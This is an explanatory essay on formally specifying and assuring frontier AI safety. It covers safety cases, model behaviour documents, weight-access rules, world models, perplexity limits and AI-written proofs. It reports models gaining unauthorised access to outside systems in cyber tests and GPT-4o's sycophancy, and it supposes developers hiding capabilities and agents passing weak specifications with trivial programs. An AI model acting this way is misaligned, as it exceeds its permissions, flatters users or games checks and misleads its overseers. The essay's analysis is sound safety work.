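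The day before the declaration, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, although it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model and the declaration concerns the company's overall progress. But someone who read only the system card would have misunderstood Anthropic's position.

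On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the investigation and had not seen the unredacted report. The policy's wording was therefore precise enough for an outsider to apply it to public evidence and reach a conclusion before the company did, even though the underlying measurement was very uncertain.

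The declaration's effect is less clear. Anthropic's policy includes plans for this situation, such as recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. The policy also has stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following these on its own. In the filing, it said it was still "evaluating the implications". Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

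The threshold has therefore affected what Anthropic tells investors and probably some of its security work, but it has not visibly delayed a model. The news appeared in a securities filing, which may matter because a misleading statement there can create legal liability. Anthropic changed the filing's wording twice in about two weeks, while the public August report still gave the older estimate.

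### Safety cases

Researchers have proposed that developers write full safety cases. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) described four arguments that a developer could use:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- The controls around the model are strong enough to prevent one.
- The model is capable of causing one but can be trusted not to.
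- Credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe.

*Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) explains how companies and governments could use safety cases, and emphasises that each one needs a stated scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

Goemans and colleagues (2024) worked out the first argument in detail for cyberattacks. Their template starts with the claim that a model lacks the capabilities to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer divides this into specific risks, such as helping an unskilled attacker break into a hospital's network. For each risk, it designs a test task that resembles the real attack, such as breaking into a practice network. The model's failure at the task, even with good tools and many attempts, supports the claim. They wrote the template in Claims Arguments Evidence, a notation with much the same purpose as Goal Structuring Notation.

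An inability argument can quickly become outdated, though. Once OpenAI could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it could not honestly have completed this template for that model and would have needed a different argument, probably about safeguards.

In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, Cârlan and colleagues (2024) proposed attaching measurable indicators to the claims in a safety case. For example, if a claim depends on a model solving fewer than 5% of certain hacking tasks and a new test gives 9%, the software marks that claim and everything that depends on it for review. This method, which borrows from safety work on self-driving cars, would deal directly with drift, but it depends on somebody choosing the right indicators. An indicator of hacking ability would not have revealed that Anthropic's classifiers were off for contractors. They demonstrated the method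 on the cyber template, not on a developer's live safety case.

Anthropic's August risk report is the closest thing to a published safety case from a major developer. Its section on misalignment, the possibility that models act against their developer's intentions, has eight numbered claims, some divided into sub-claims. They cover several of Clymer and colleagues' arguments. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, an argument from inability. Claims 2 to 4 concern how misaligned the models might be, and so how far Anthropic can trust them. Claims 5 and 6 are that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm.

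Claim 7 is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has considered the important ways things could go wrong. It serves the same purpose as assumption A1 in the infusion pump argument, that there are no other serious hazards, and is just as hard to prove. Stating it separately is good practice because critics can then challenge it directly.

The report is still not a full safety case. In it, Anthropic argues that certain catastrophic risks are low, whereas a safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, which requires a standard for "safe enough". Google DeepMind has said that it reviews safety cases before launching models that reach certain capability levels, but the reviews are internal. No major developer appears to have published a full safety case for a frontier model.

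No developer appears to have published one in a formal notation either. Anthropic's misalignment argument looks somewhat mathematical, since it divides the total risk into terms and treats each as a product of probabilities. But it supports those terms in prose, with ratings such as "low" and "somewhat low". A program could check that the report includes every term, but not whether a rating of "low" was justified.

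### Behaviour documents

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long prose documents on how their models should act. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior". The Model Spec is written in ordinary English, so "formal" can only mean official. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. In January 2026 it replaced an earlier list of principles with a much longer text that also explains the reasons behind them.

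OpenAI keeps its Model Spec current and has revised it repeatedly since publishing the first version in May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update of 18 August 2026 added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and removed outdated guidance for models that did not reason before answering. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another update on 29 October that covers subjects including human oversight and memory.

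Architecture descriptions rarely got this much attention. An important difference is that AI developers use these documents, or closely related ones, to make the product.

In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described one way to do this with the company's safety policies, which are also prose:

1. Researchers give a model a difficult request along with the relevant policy, and it writes out its reasoning and an answer.
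2. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the result, and the researchers keep the good examples.
3. They train the model on these examples with the policy text removed, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy by itself.
4. In further training, a grader with access to the policy rewards better answers.

The office assistant's rule shows why this was not possible with earlier software. A compiler cannot use "Check with the user before sending a message the user would not expect". But a language model can write a thousand situations in which the rule might apply, and a second model can judge whether the assistant followed it. Its judgements can be wrong, but the developer can use the rule without first defining "expect".

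A prose policy used in training has some of the advantages of a Koala description, which Philips developers had to maintain because they built the product from it. If the policy is wrong, the model tends to learn the wrong behaviour, so the staff responsible for the model have a reason to correct the text. The policy also helps them evaluate the trained model, because it describes what a good answer looks like. Neither use required formal precision.

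However, training is much less reliable than a compiler. If two principles in a behaviour document conflict, training continues without an error, and the model learns some mixture of the two, perhaps a different one in each situation.

Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two reasonable values, such as respecting a user's wishes and protecting the user from harm. They gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored how strongly each response favoured each value. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

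If a specification gives clear guidance, models trained on it should respond similarly, so disagreement may reveal a gap or a contradiction. This inference is weak when comparing models from different companies, since their specifications differ. But when the researchers tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common in the cases with high disagreement. In some of these cases, the principles contradicted each other or were too vague to settle the matter. The AI models used as judges also often disagreed about whether a response complied, so some apparent violations may be disputes about what the Model Spec means.

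*SpecEval* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test of consistency, which requires at a minimum that a developer's model satisfy the developer's own document when another of the developer's models is the judge. It found compliance gaps of up to 20% across 16 models from six developers. OpenAI has also published early results on how well its models follow the Model Spec, and acknowledged that they could still improve.

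Anyone with access to a model can run such tests by asking it questions and comparing the answers with the published text. METR needed private data and interviews to check the August risk report, and outsiders usually can't compare an architecture description with a company's code. Behaviour documents are therefore the easiest of the three for outsiders to check, at least for behaviour that appears in ordinary conversation. These tests reveal much less about what a model would do in rare situations, or when it can detect that it is being tested.

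A clear rule may not affect a release if nobody tests whether the model follows it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. The Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy. OpenAI later said that its pre-release evaluations had not specifically tracked sycophancy, and that it had released the update even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

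## What can be specified formally about a frontier AI system

Nobody could have written OpenAI's rule against sycophancy in logic, because no exact definition separates a friendly answer from a flattering one. Other safety requirements are much easier to define. Consider these two:

- No process without permission P can read the model weights.
- The model never gives material help to someone building a pathogen.

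The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Developers worry both about models helping with biological weapons and about theft of the weights. The first concern was the reason for the extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was mainly to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

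### Who can read the weights

An access-control model lists which processes (running programs) may read or write which files, and which processes can take on another's identity. Engineers could define access to the weights with a few rules:

```
Holds(weights)
CanRead(p)  if  MayRead(p, f) and Holds(f)
CanRead(p)  if  CanBecome(p, q) and CanRead(q)
Holds(f)    if  CanRead(p) and MayWrite(p, f)
```

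`Holds(f)` means that file *f* might contain a copy of the weights. The requirement is that every process *p* that satisfies `CanRead(p)` must also satisfy `HasP(p)`.

Suppose a nightly backup program has permission to read a model's weights file and a program that tidies up old logs does not. The backup program can also write to a shared folder that the log program can read. A checker applies the access rules repeatedly until they produce nothing new. It finds that the backup program could copy the weights to the folder, where the log program could read them. The search must end because the system has a finite number of processes and files. An engineer can then remove the backup program's access to the folder and run the check again.

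The last rule is deliberately cautious, since the backup program may never put the weights in that folder. But it also counts every customer's program as able to read the weights, because the server that runs the model reads them and sends replies to customers. The engineers therefore need an exception for replies, perhaps with a limit on their size. Even here, somebody has to decide what "read" means, but the engineers can agree on a definition in a meeting and write it down.

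### What counts as material help

The second requirement is hard to specify formally because it refers to things the system doesn't track. An operating system keeps track of processes and files, but it has no record of who is building a pathogen. The model usually has only the user's text to go on, and a vaccine researcher and an attacker can send exactly the same question.

The engineers would next have to define "help", which compares what happens with the model's answer to what would have happened without it. They could write:

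Help(*u*) = Pr(*u* succeeds with the model) − Pr(*u* succeeds without it)

and require Help(*u*) to be less than some limit δ for every user *u*. This looks formal, but nobody can calculate either probability for a particular person. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a practical substitute. Testers ask novices to carry out a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with access to a model and some without, and compare their success rates. That gives an average for one group of novices under test conditions. If 8 out of 50 succeed with the model and 5 out of 50 without it, the difference is 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The model might have made no difference, or it might have more than doubled the success rate.

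Defining "material" requires choosing a value for δ, and experiments can't determine that value. Six points might seem small for most crimes but intolerable for one that could kill thousands of people.

"Never" is also hard to enforce, because an attacker can spread questions over many conversations and accounts. Twenty answers that each add half a point would all pass a limit of one point per answer, but together they could add ten points. A filter that examines one answer at a time therefore can't enforce the requirement, even with a perfect definition of "help".

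Finally, the checker needs something to check against. It can use the list of permissions for the weights, but for the pathogen it would need a model of how text changes what a person manages to do in a laboratory.

### World model, specification and verifier

Some researchers want to build such models of the outside world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states the property the system should have, and a verifier establishes that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.

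An infusion pump shows how this could work. Suppose an AI system chooses the dose every hour. If *x* is the amount of the drug in the patient's blood in milligrams, *k* is the fraction still there an hour later and *u* is the new dose, then

*x*(next hour) = *k* · *x* + *u*

In the world model, a fraction *k* of the drug in the patient's body remains after an hour, with *k* between 0.5 and 0.8 depending on the patient. The specification is that the amount in the body, *x*, never exceeds 10 milligrams. A simple limiter prevents the AI from giving more than 2 milligrams an hour. If *x* is at most 10 now, then in an hour it is at most 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10, so a patient who starts within the limit stays within it. This proof holds for any dose the AI requests, so the verifier doesn't have to examine the AI.

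Dalrymple and colleagues wanted the world model to cover all the system's potential future effects that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the range of possibilities, as the range for *k* does. They did not require a complete model of the world, so the pump's model can leave out everything about the hospital except the patient's blood.

Now suppose a nurse connects the pump to a patient with failing kidneys, whose body retains 90% of the drug each hour. The amount can rise from 10 to 11 in the first hour, and it will approach 20 if the pump keeps giving the maximum dose. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes a model of the pump's surroundings that this patient does not fit.

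### Can anyone write the world model?

The pump needs only one equation, but critics doubt that the method extends to the dangers people fear most from AI. Physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, a developer would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions before proving anything about a real situation. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes this case for biology. The speaker thought formally modelling the effects of molecules on the human body would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and pointed out that scientists don't know what much of our RNA does.

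Supporters can reply that the world model only has to be cautious, not complete. This works for the pump, which is still useful under a cautious limit. It works badly for the pathogen because, without a good model of which answers help an attacker, the cautious choice is to treat nearly every answer about biology as dangerous, which would make the system useless to the vaccine researcher.

Proponents of formal methods argue that their limited use so far is a poor guide to the future, because AI systems will become much better at mathematics and attackers will become more dangerous. They were right about the mathematics, since AI has now solved the Riemann hypothesis. But mathematicians have had an exact statement of that problem since 1859. Even an AI system that can prove almost anything needs an exact statement to prove, and nobody has yet turned "the model gives no material help" into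 one.

A third possibility is to learn the world model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes AI agents whose learned models predict well and can be analyzed formally. It cites research in which a learned model's error can be measured, and engineers could include that error in a proof. If the pump's model might be wrong by 0.1 milligrams an hour, the amount could reach 10.1, and lowering the maximum dose to 1.9 would restore the guarantee.

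A model's measured error depends on which patients it was tested on. Yu (2026) warns in the review *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that a world model is safe. A model that is right about 99.9% of patients may still be wrong about everyone with failing kidneys. Errors can also come from faulty observations, or from feedback that the system later learns from.

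Another FAR.AI talk, *Provably Safe AI*, proposed making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, and compared this to the rules for selling drugs. The comparison is reasonable, but drug companies get their safety figures from clinical trials, so it supports measured bounds, like those from the experiment with novices, at least as much as it supports proofs.

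### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas may be Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple originally led. Ammann, its current director, writes in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that the programme began in 2024 to demonstrate that frontier AI could be economically useful in business-critical and safety-critical work.

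ARIA then cancelled a large part of the programme shortly before applications closed (ARIA, 2025). That part would have funded a team to develop the machine-learning capabilities the method needed. But after seeing the progress of the last four or five frontier models, ARIA's staff expected many of those capabilities to arrive anyway, and thought they would probably not choose any of the applicants. They put more effort into the programme's tools instead. In 2026, under new leadership, ARIA announced a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics.

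ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, with £22 million in total funding, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production software and hardware. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA does not appear to have published results from them yet, so the funding shows that ARIA considers the question promising but is not evidence that the method works.

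The change of direction fits the critics' argument fairly well. Engineers design chips and software and can write down the rules these should follow. *Formal Verification is Overrated* also broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but does not treat this as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. Verifying a phone's software would make the phone harder for an AI-assisted attacker to break into, but would not make the AI less likely to help the attacker.

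### Proofs about the network itself

Researchers have also tried to prove properties of neural networks directly. The property they most often try to prove is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. For example, a car's vision system should still recognise a stop sign if every pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker.

One method calculates a range for each neuron from the ranges of its inputs. This is quick, but the ranges can be much too wide. Suppose *x* is between 0.9 and 1.1, and a network passes it unchanged through two neurons and subtracts one output from the other. The difference is always 0, but a verifier that treats the two neurons separately can only conclude that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. In a deep network, this error builds up from layer to layer until the ranges are too wide to be useful.

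The exact alternative is to split the problem into cases. In many networks each neuron is either "off", with an output of zero, or "on". If the verifier can't determine whether 30 of the neurons are on or off, it may have to consider 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion. Good software can rule out most of them without examining each one, but the worst case still grows exponentially with the number of undetermined neurons.

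It is hard to say how large a network researchers can formally verify. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned web summary that is only a rough guide, puts the limit at about a million neurons in specialised cases. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had about 4.7 million comparable units (96 layers of 49,152). It applied all of them to every token, a short piece of text, so processing a 1,000-token prompt means evaluating units about 4.7 billion times. GPT-3 also had other components that are harder to analyse.

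Faster verifiers would not solve the problem of choosing which property to verify. Robustness to small input changes is a reasonable requirement for a system that recognizes road signs, because a slightly brighter stop sign is still a stop sign. It is often the wrong requirement for an assistant, because a small change can reverse an instruction's meaning, as when one letter turns "do not delete the files" into "do now delete the files".

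*Provably Safe AI* illustrates a different approach with what the speaker called a toy example. Researchers used an automated tool to extract a Python program from a network that had learned to add numbers. They then proved, in the verification language Dafny, that the program's algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including numbers that were not in the training data. The proof covers the extracted program, so it applies to the network only if the extraction was faithful. A developer could avoid this problem by shipping the program instead of the network, but the program would have to do everything the network does, and nobody has extracted such a program from a frontier model.

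### Test networks connected to the internet

Even a very simple model of an AI system's environment can be wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts for all four tests stated that the model had no internet access, but each time a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

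Suppose the engineers had written a formal specification for the test: for every connection *c*, destination(*c*) is inside the test network. If their model of the network had matched the prompt, it would have contained no route to the internet. They could then have proved the specification in one line, but the proof would have been useless because the real network had such a route.

Anthropic ran the models without the cybersecurity safeguards it includes in its released products, which is standard for such tests. It believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The same outside company had built all four tests, so one mistake by that company could affect several models.

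Anthropic also had trouble finding where the assumption had failed. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search had missed other transcripts of tests with internet access, and in August a fourth incident, from January, turned up among them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

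A direct check before each test would have taken much less work. The test machine could try to contact an outside address that the engineers control, and the test would start only if the attempt failed. This conformance check could miss a connection that works only for other addresses, but it would probably detect ordinary internet access. Anthropic has since set requirements for outside partners that test its unreleased models without these safeguards.

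An accurate description would not have prevented every incident of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers had deliberately given the model internet access and it still took unauthorised actions. In the four incidents, Anthropic found that its models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic wants its models to behave properly even when other protections fail, and a proof about the network can't establish that they will.

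### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a safety limit that looks easy to formalise because it is a single number. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman backed the measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people.

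To calculate perplexity, a tester takes a text of *N* tokens and records the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), where *n* = *N*

If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is about 2.8. A better model gives the real text higher probabilities and so has a lower perplexity. The limit is therefore a minimum: for every model *m*, perplexity(*m*) ≥ *L*. ("Loss", which developers often quote instead, is the natural logarithm of perplexity.)

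A program can check that inequality, though it can't check for material help in the same way. But under Pachocki's proposal, developers would stay above the limit only until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached some concrete milestone, and that milestone has no formula. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

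Perplexity also needs careful definition because it depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose a second model divides the same text into three tokens instead of four and also gives the whole text a probability of 1/64. Its perplexity is higher, at 4, although it predicts the text equally well. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), argued in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that differences in tokens and training data make the scores hard to compare or regulate. This problem is probably solvable. Developers could measure prediction per character, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test data.

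Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised more serious objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed Pachocki's figures and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a basis for a limit.

The first is that it measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's version of a general index of capability:

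| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A minimum loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concluded that loss can indicate the least a model is likely to be capable of, but not the most. A low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a safety limit has to infer from a high loss that a model is not too capable, and the table shows that this doesn't follow.

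Kaplan's second objection is that developers could worsen a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. Larsen and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give the extreme example of a very capable model trained never to write the letter Z. It would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and would satisfy any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in training. The auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to reveal abilities the developer had hidden.

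The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

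Pachocki had already acknowledged that the measure leaves out progress after pretraining, and had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Larsen and colleagues still favoured a perplexity limit because they thought it would slow development and could be improved later. Their other main worry was that developers would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so capabilities could jump if someone stole those methods or a developer abandoned the limit.

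Kaplan would add three other measures: capability after all training, the ability to evade safety monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about, but harder to measure. METR's estimate of the speedup, for example, depended heavily on a single assumption about task difficulty. Developers can calculate perplexity much more precisely, but it measures danger less directly.

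### Connecting a specification to what it describes

Rules about the software around a model seem easiest to formalise. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Expressed in logic, the rule is that if a researcher uses model *m* for this purpose at time *t*, then *t* must be at least 14 days after training ended. "Improve" is vague, but the company could block all use of a new model during that period except for named safety tests, and access logs would show whether it had done so.

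Another rule could require a classifier to examine every reply before it leaves the company's servers. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for almost a year. A program could have looked for this gap without a definition of a biological weapon, by comparing the log of replies with the log of classifier results. It might have found the gap on the first day if the contractors' conversations were in the log of replies.

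Many ADLs had a narrow scope, and these rules do too. A developer could follow all of them and still release a model that helps an attacker, because the classifier might examine the attacker's conversation and miss the danger. Koala's narrow scope didn't matter much to Philips, which never expected a Koala description to show that a television was safe. Formal safety specifications are more likely to mislead people, because someone could easily call an AI system "provably safe" when the proof only covers access to its weights.

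A formal description of access rules is less likely to drift from the system it describes if the operating system reads the same policy file that the checker examines. An engineer who changes that file also changes who can read the weights, much as with infrastructure as code. A bug in the operating system or the theft of a disk could still expose the weights.

World models can't have the same kind of link. Philips could generate a television's connections from a Koala description, but a hospital can only compare an equation with its patients. For a patient who has 10 milligrams of the drug in their blood and receives 2 more, the pump's world model predicts between 7 and 10 an hour later. If a blood test shows 11, the pump should stop and alert a nurse. A developer has no equivalent test for whether its model has given material help with a pathogen, and might find out only after an attack.

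## Experiments with AI that writes specifications and proofs

If ADLs failed because their tools were poor and engineers lacked the training to use them, AI should remove much of the obstacle. AI agents can now write formal specifications and proofs in languages that most engineers have never learned. They have become very good at proofs, but their specifications are less reliable, especially when the requirement is vague or the system is large.

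### Benchmarks for verified code

Researchers measure progress with fixed sets of tasks called benchmarks. In "vericoding", a model receives a formal specification and writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A verification tool then checks the proof. Dafny's verifier works out many of the proof steps itself. Lean, a proof assistant, checks every step of a formal proof but usually needs the model to supply more of them.

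Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Of the Dafny tasks, 82% were solved by at least one of the nine models tested, compared with only 27% of the main Lean set. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, wrote 189 Lean tasks that also test whether a model can write the specification. *CLEVER* (2025), which has 161 tasks, is stricter because the model must prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden one written by a person.

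Later researchers got much better results on most of these benchmarks, although they often used better tools or allowed more attempts. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used VERINA again in *P³*, and Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used CLEVER again in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) used part of the vericoding benchmark. *AxDafny* (2026) used DafnyBench, an older set of programs that lack only the hints Dafny needs to verify them.

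| Benchmark | What the model writes | Best model at launch | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, 782 tasks | Proof hints | 68% | 92.7% |
| VERINA, 189 tasks | A proof at launch, a program and proof later | 4.9% | 77.2% |
| CLEVER, 161 tasks | Specification, program and proofs | 1 task | 59 tasks |
| Vericoding, main Lean set | Program and proof | 17.9% | 24.6% on 423 of the tasks, with reasoning switched off |

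The newest models are better still. Li and Wang (2026), in *AutoSpec*, gave eight coding agents 159 Rust programs with human-written specifications. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 3.8% of the programs correct, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0%. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that agents running on Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems in another benchmark, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. The programs and earlier proofs were public, so the model may have memorized some useful hints, but it still had to turn them into Lean proofs.

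Most of these programs are short. *Vero* (2026) tested agents on 43 whole repositories, and the best agent, GPT-5.5, fully solved 27 of them.

A proof can also apply to something slightly different from the program. Li and Wang's tool automatically translates Rust into Lean, but it replaces the computer's rounded decimals with exact numbers, so the proof covers a version of the calculation without rounding.

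Documentation still matters, although its readers may now be AI agents. Li and Wang found that agents had trouble navigating the translation tool and its libraries, and that general guidance substantially improved their results.

### Proofs in mathematics

AI has also made formal proofs of new mathematics much cheaper. On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI had a Lean version the next day, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, a Chinese news report. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, the company estimated that finding solutions to ten open problems took about $2,000 worth of tokens. The model then formalised each argument in Lean. (The $2,000 does not include that step.)

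Mathematicians had stated the local smoothing conjecture in 1991, so the model had a fixed target, but somebody still had to translate it into Lean. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a mistake in the translation causes no error message and leaves "a theorem that is true and off target".

Readers also need to know which statement Lean checked. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. OpenAI also concludes in its papers that infinitely many such spaces exist. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that the central theorem Lean accepted covers only one.

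Mathematicians can compare a Lean statement with the published conjecture. Software engineers checking a specification often have only a bug report or a sentence from a customer, written by someone who may not have considered the difficult cases.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose an engineer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and writes this specification:

```
for every input list xs, and all positions i < j in sort(xs):
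    sort(xs)[i] <= sort(xs)[j]
```

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that no number in the output be larger than a later one. An AI agent could satisfy it with a program that always returns an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so the proof is about one line long, and a proof assistant would correctly accept it.

The engineer left out the requirement that the output contain the same elements as the input. This is surprisingly easy to get wrong. In the table below, each row adds a requirement to those above it, and the input is always [3, 1, 1]:

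| Requirement added | A program that passes | Its output |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Returns an empty list | [ ] |
| The output is as long as the input | Returns zeros | [0, 0, 0] |
| Every output number occurs in the input | Repeats the smallest number | [1, 1, 1] |
| Every input number occurs in the output | Keeps the right values but the wrong number of copies | [1, 3, 3] |
| Every number occurs equally often in both | Sorts the list | [1, 1, 3] |

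The final specification allows only the correct output, but a program that meets it could still be too slow to use. It might try every possible order until it finds one that works, which could take more than a trillion attempts for 15 different numbers. In five cases, agents in the *Vero* experiments replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specifications. They proved all 250 specifications this way, compared with 201 when they had to keep the original algorithms. The specifications evidently didn't cover whatever advantages the original algorithms had.

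A specification can also be too strict. If the engineer requires each number to be larger than the one before it, no program can sort [3, 1, 1] without losing a number. A more common mistake is to write "and" instead of "if". It is sensible to require that "for every *i*, if *i* is a position in the list, then the number there is positive". But "for every *i*, *i* is a position in the list and the number there is positive" requires a list of three numbers to have a millionth position. Sosso and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 15 of CLEVER's reference specifications.

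CLEVER treats two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both. Two specifications that no program can satisfy therefore count as equivalent, whatever they were meant to require. Sosso and colleagues found two cases in which Claude proved such an equivalence.

Similar gaps can occur in safety rules. The formal rule for the office assistant required someone to approve each message before the assistant sent it. If a message keeps its identification number after an edit, the assistant could get approval for a harmless draft, rewrite it and send the new version. A proof that the mail software satisfies the rule would be correct, even though nobody had approved the text that was sent.

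### How often the specifications are wrong

Specifications written by people are not a very reliable standard for judging those written by AI. Sosso and colleagues had three AI agents attempt the CLEVER tasks and report any errors they found. The resulting audit identified 80 of the 161 reference specifications, all written by people, as faulty. The CLEVER team reviewed the findings and accepted all of them. Claude had proved programs correct against 34 of the faulty specifications, so a successful proof often did not reveal the fault.

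The agents' own specifications were better. With some general guidance, Claude wrote specifications that were defensible readings of the English descriptions for 157 of the 161 tasks. The agents judged this themselves, although the researchers inspected Claude's work. For small exercises like these, with fairly clear descriptions, AI may already write specifications more reliably than people do.

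Translation causes other errors. Bursuc and colleagues used AI to translate many of their specifications from one language to another. In a small sample of tasks that models had solved, they found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

Real software is harder to specify. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote specifications from vague descriptions and large existing codebases. On average, only 56% of its specifications passed an audit by other AI agents. The usual fault was an omission, such as describing one function correctly but ignoring another that the fix also had to change.

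Ma and colleagues also tested whether a specification helped an agent fix the problem:

| What the agent had | Fixes that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| No specification | 85.0% |
| A formal specification it wrote itself, and a verifier | 84.8% |
| A correct formal specification and a verifier | 95.1% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

The formal results are averages over three verification tools. A correct specification helped, but the researchers' system had written it with access to the known fix and the hidden tests. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra information about the problem, such as which functions needed changing.

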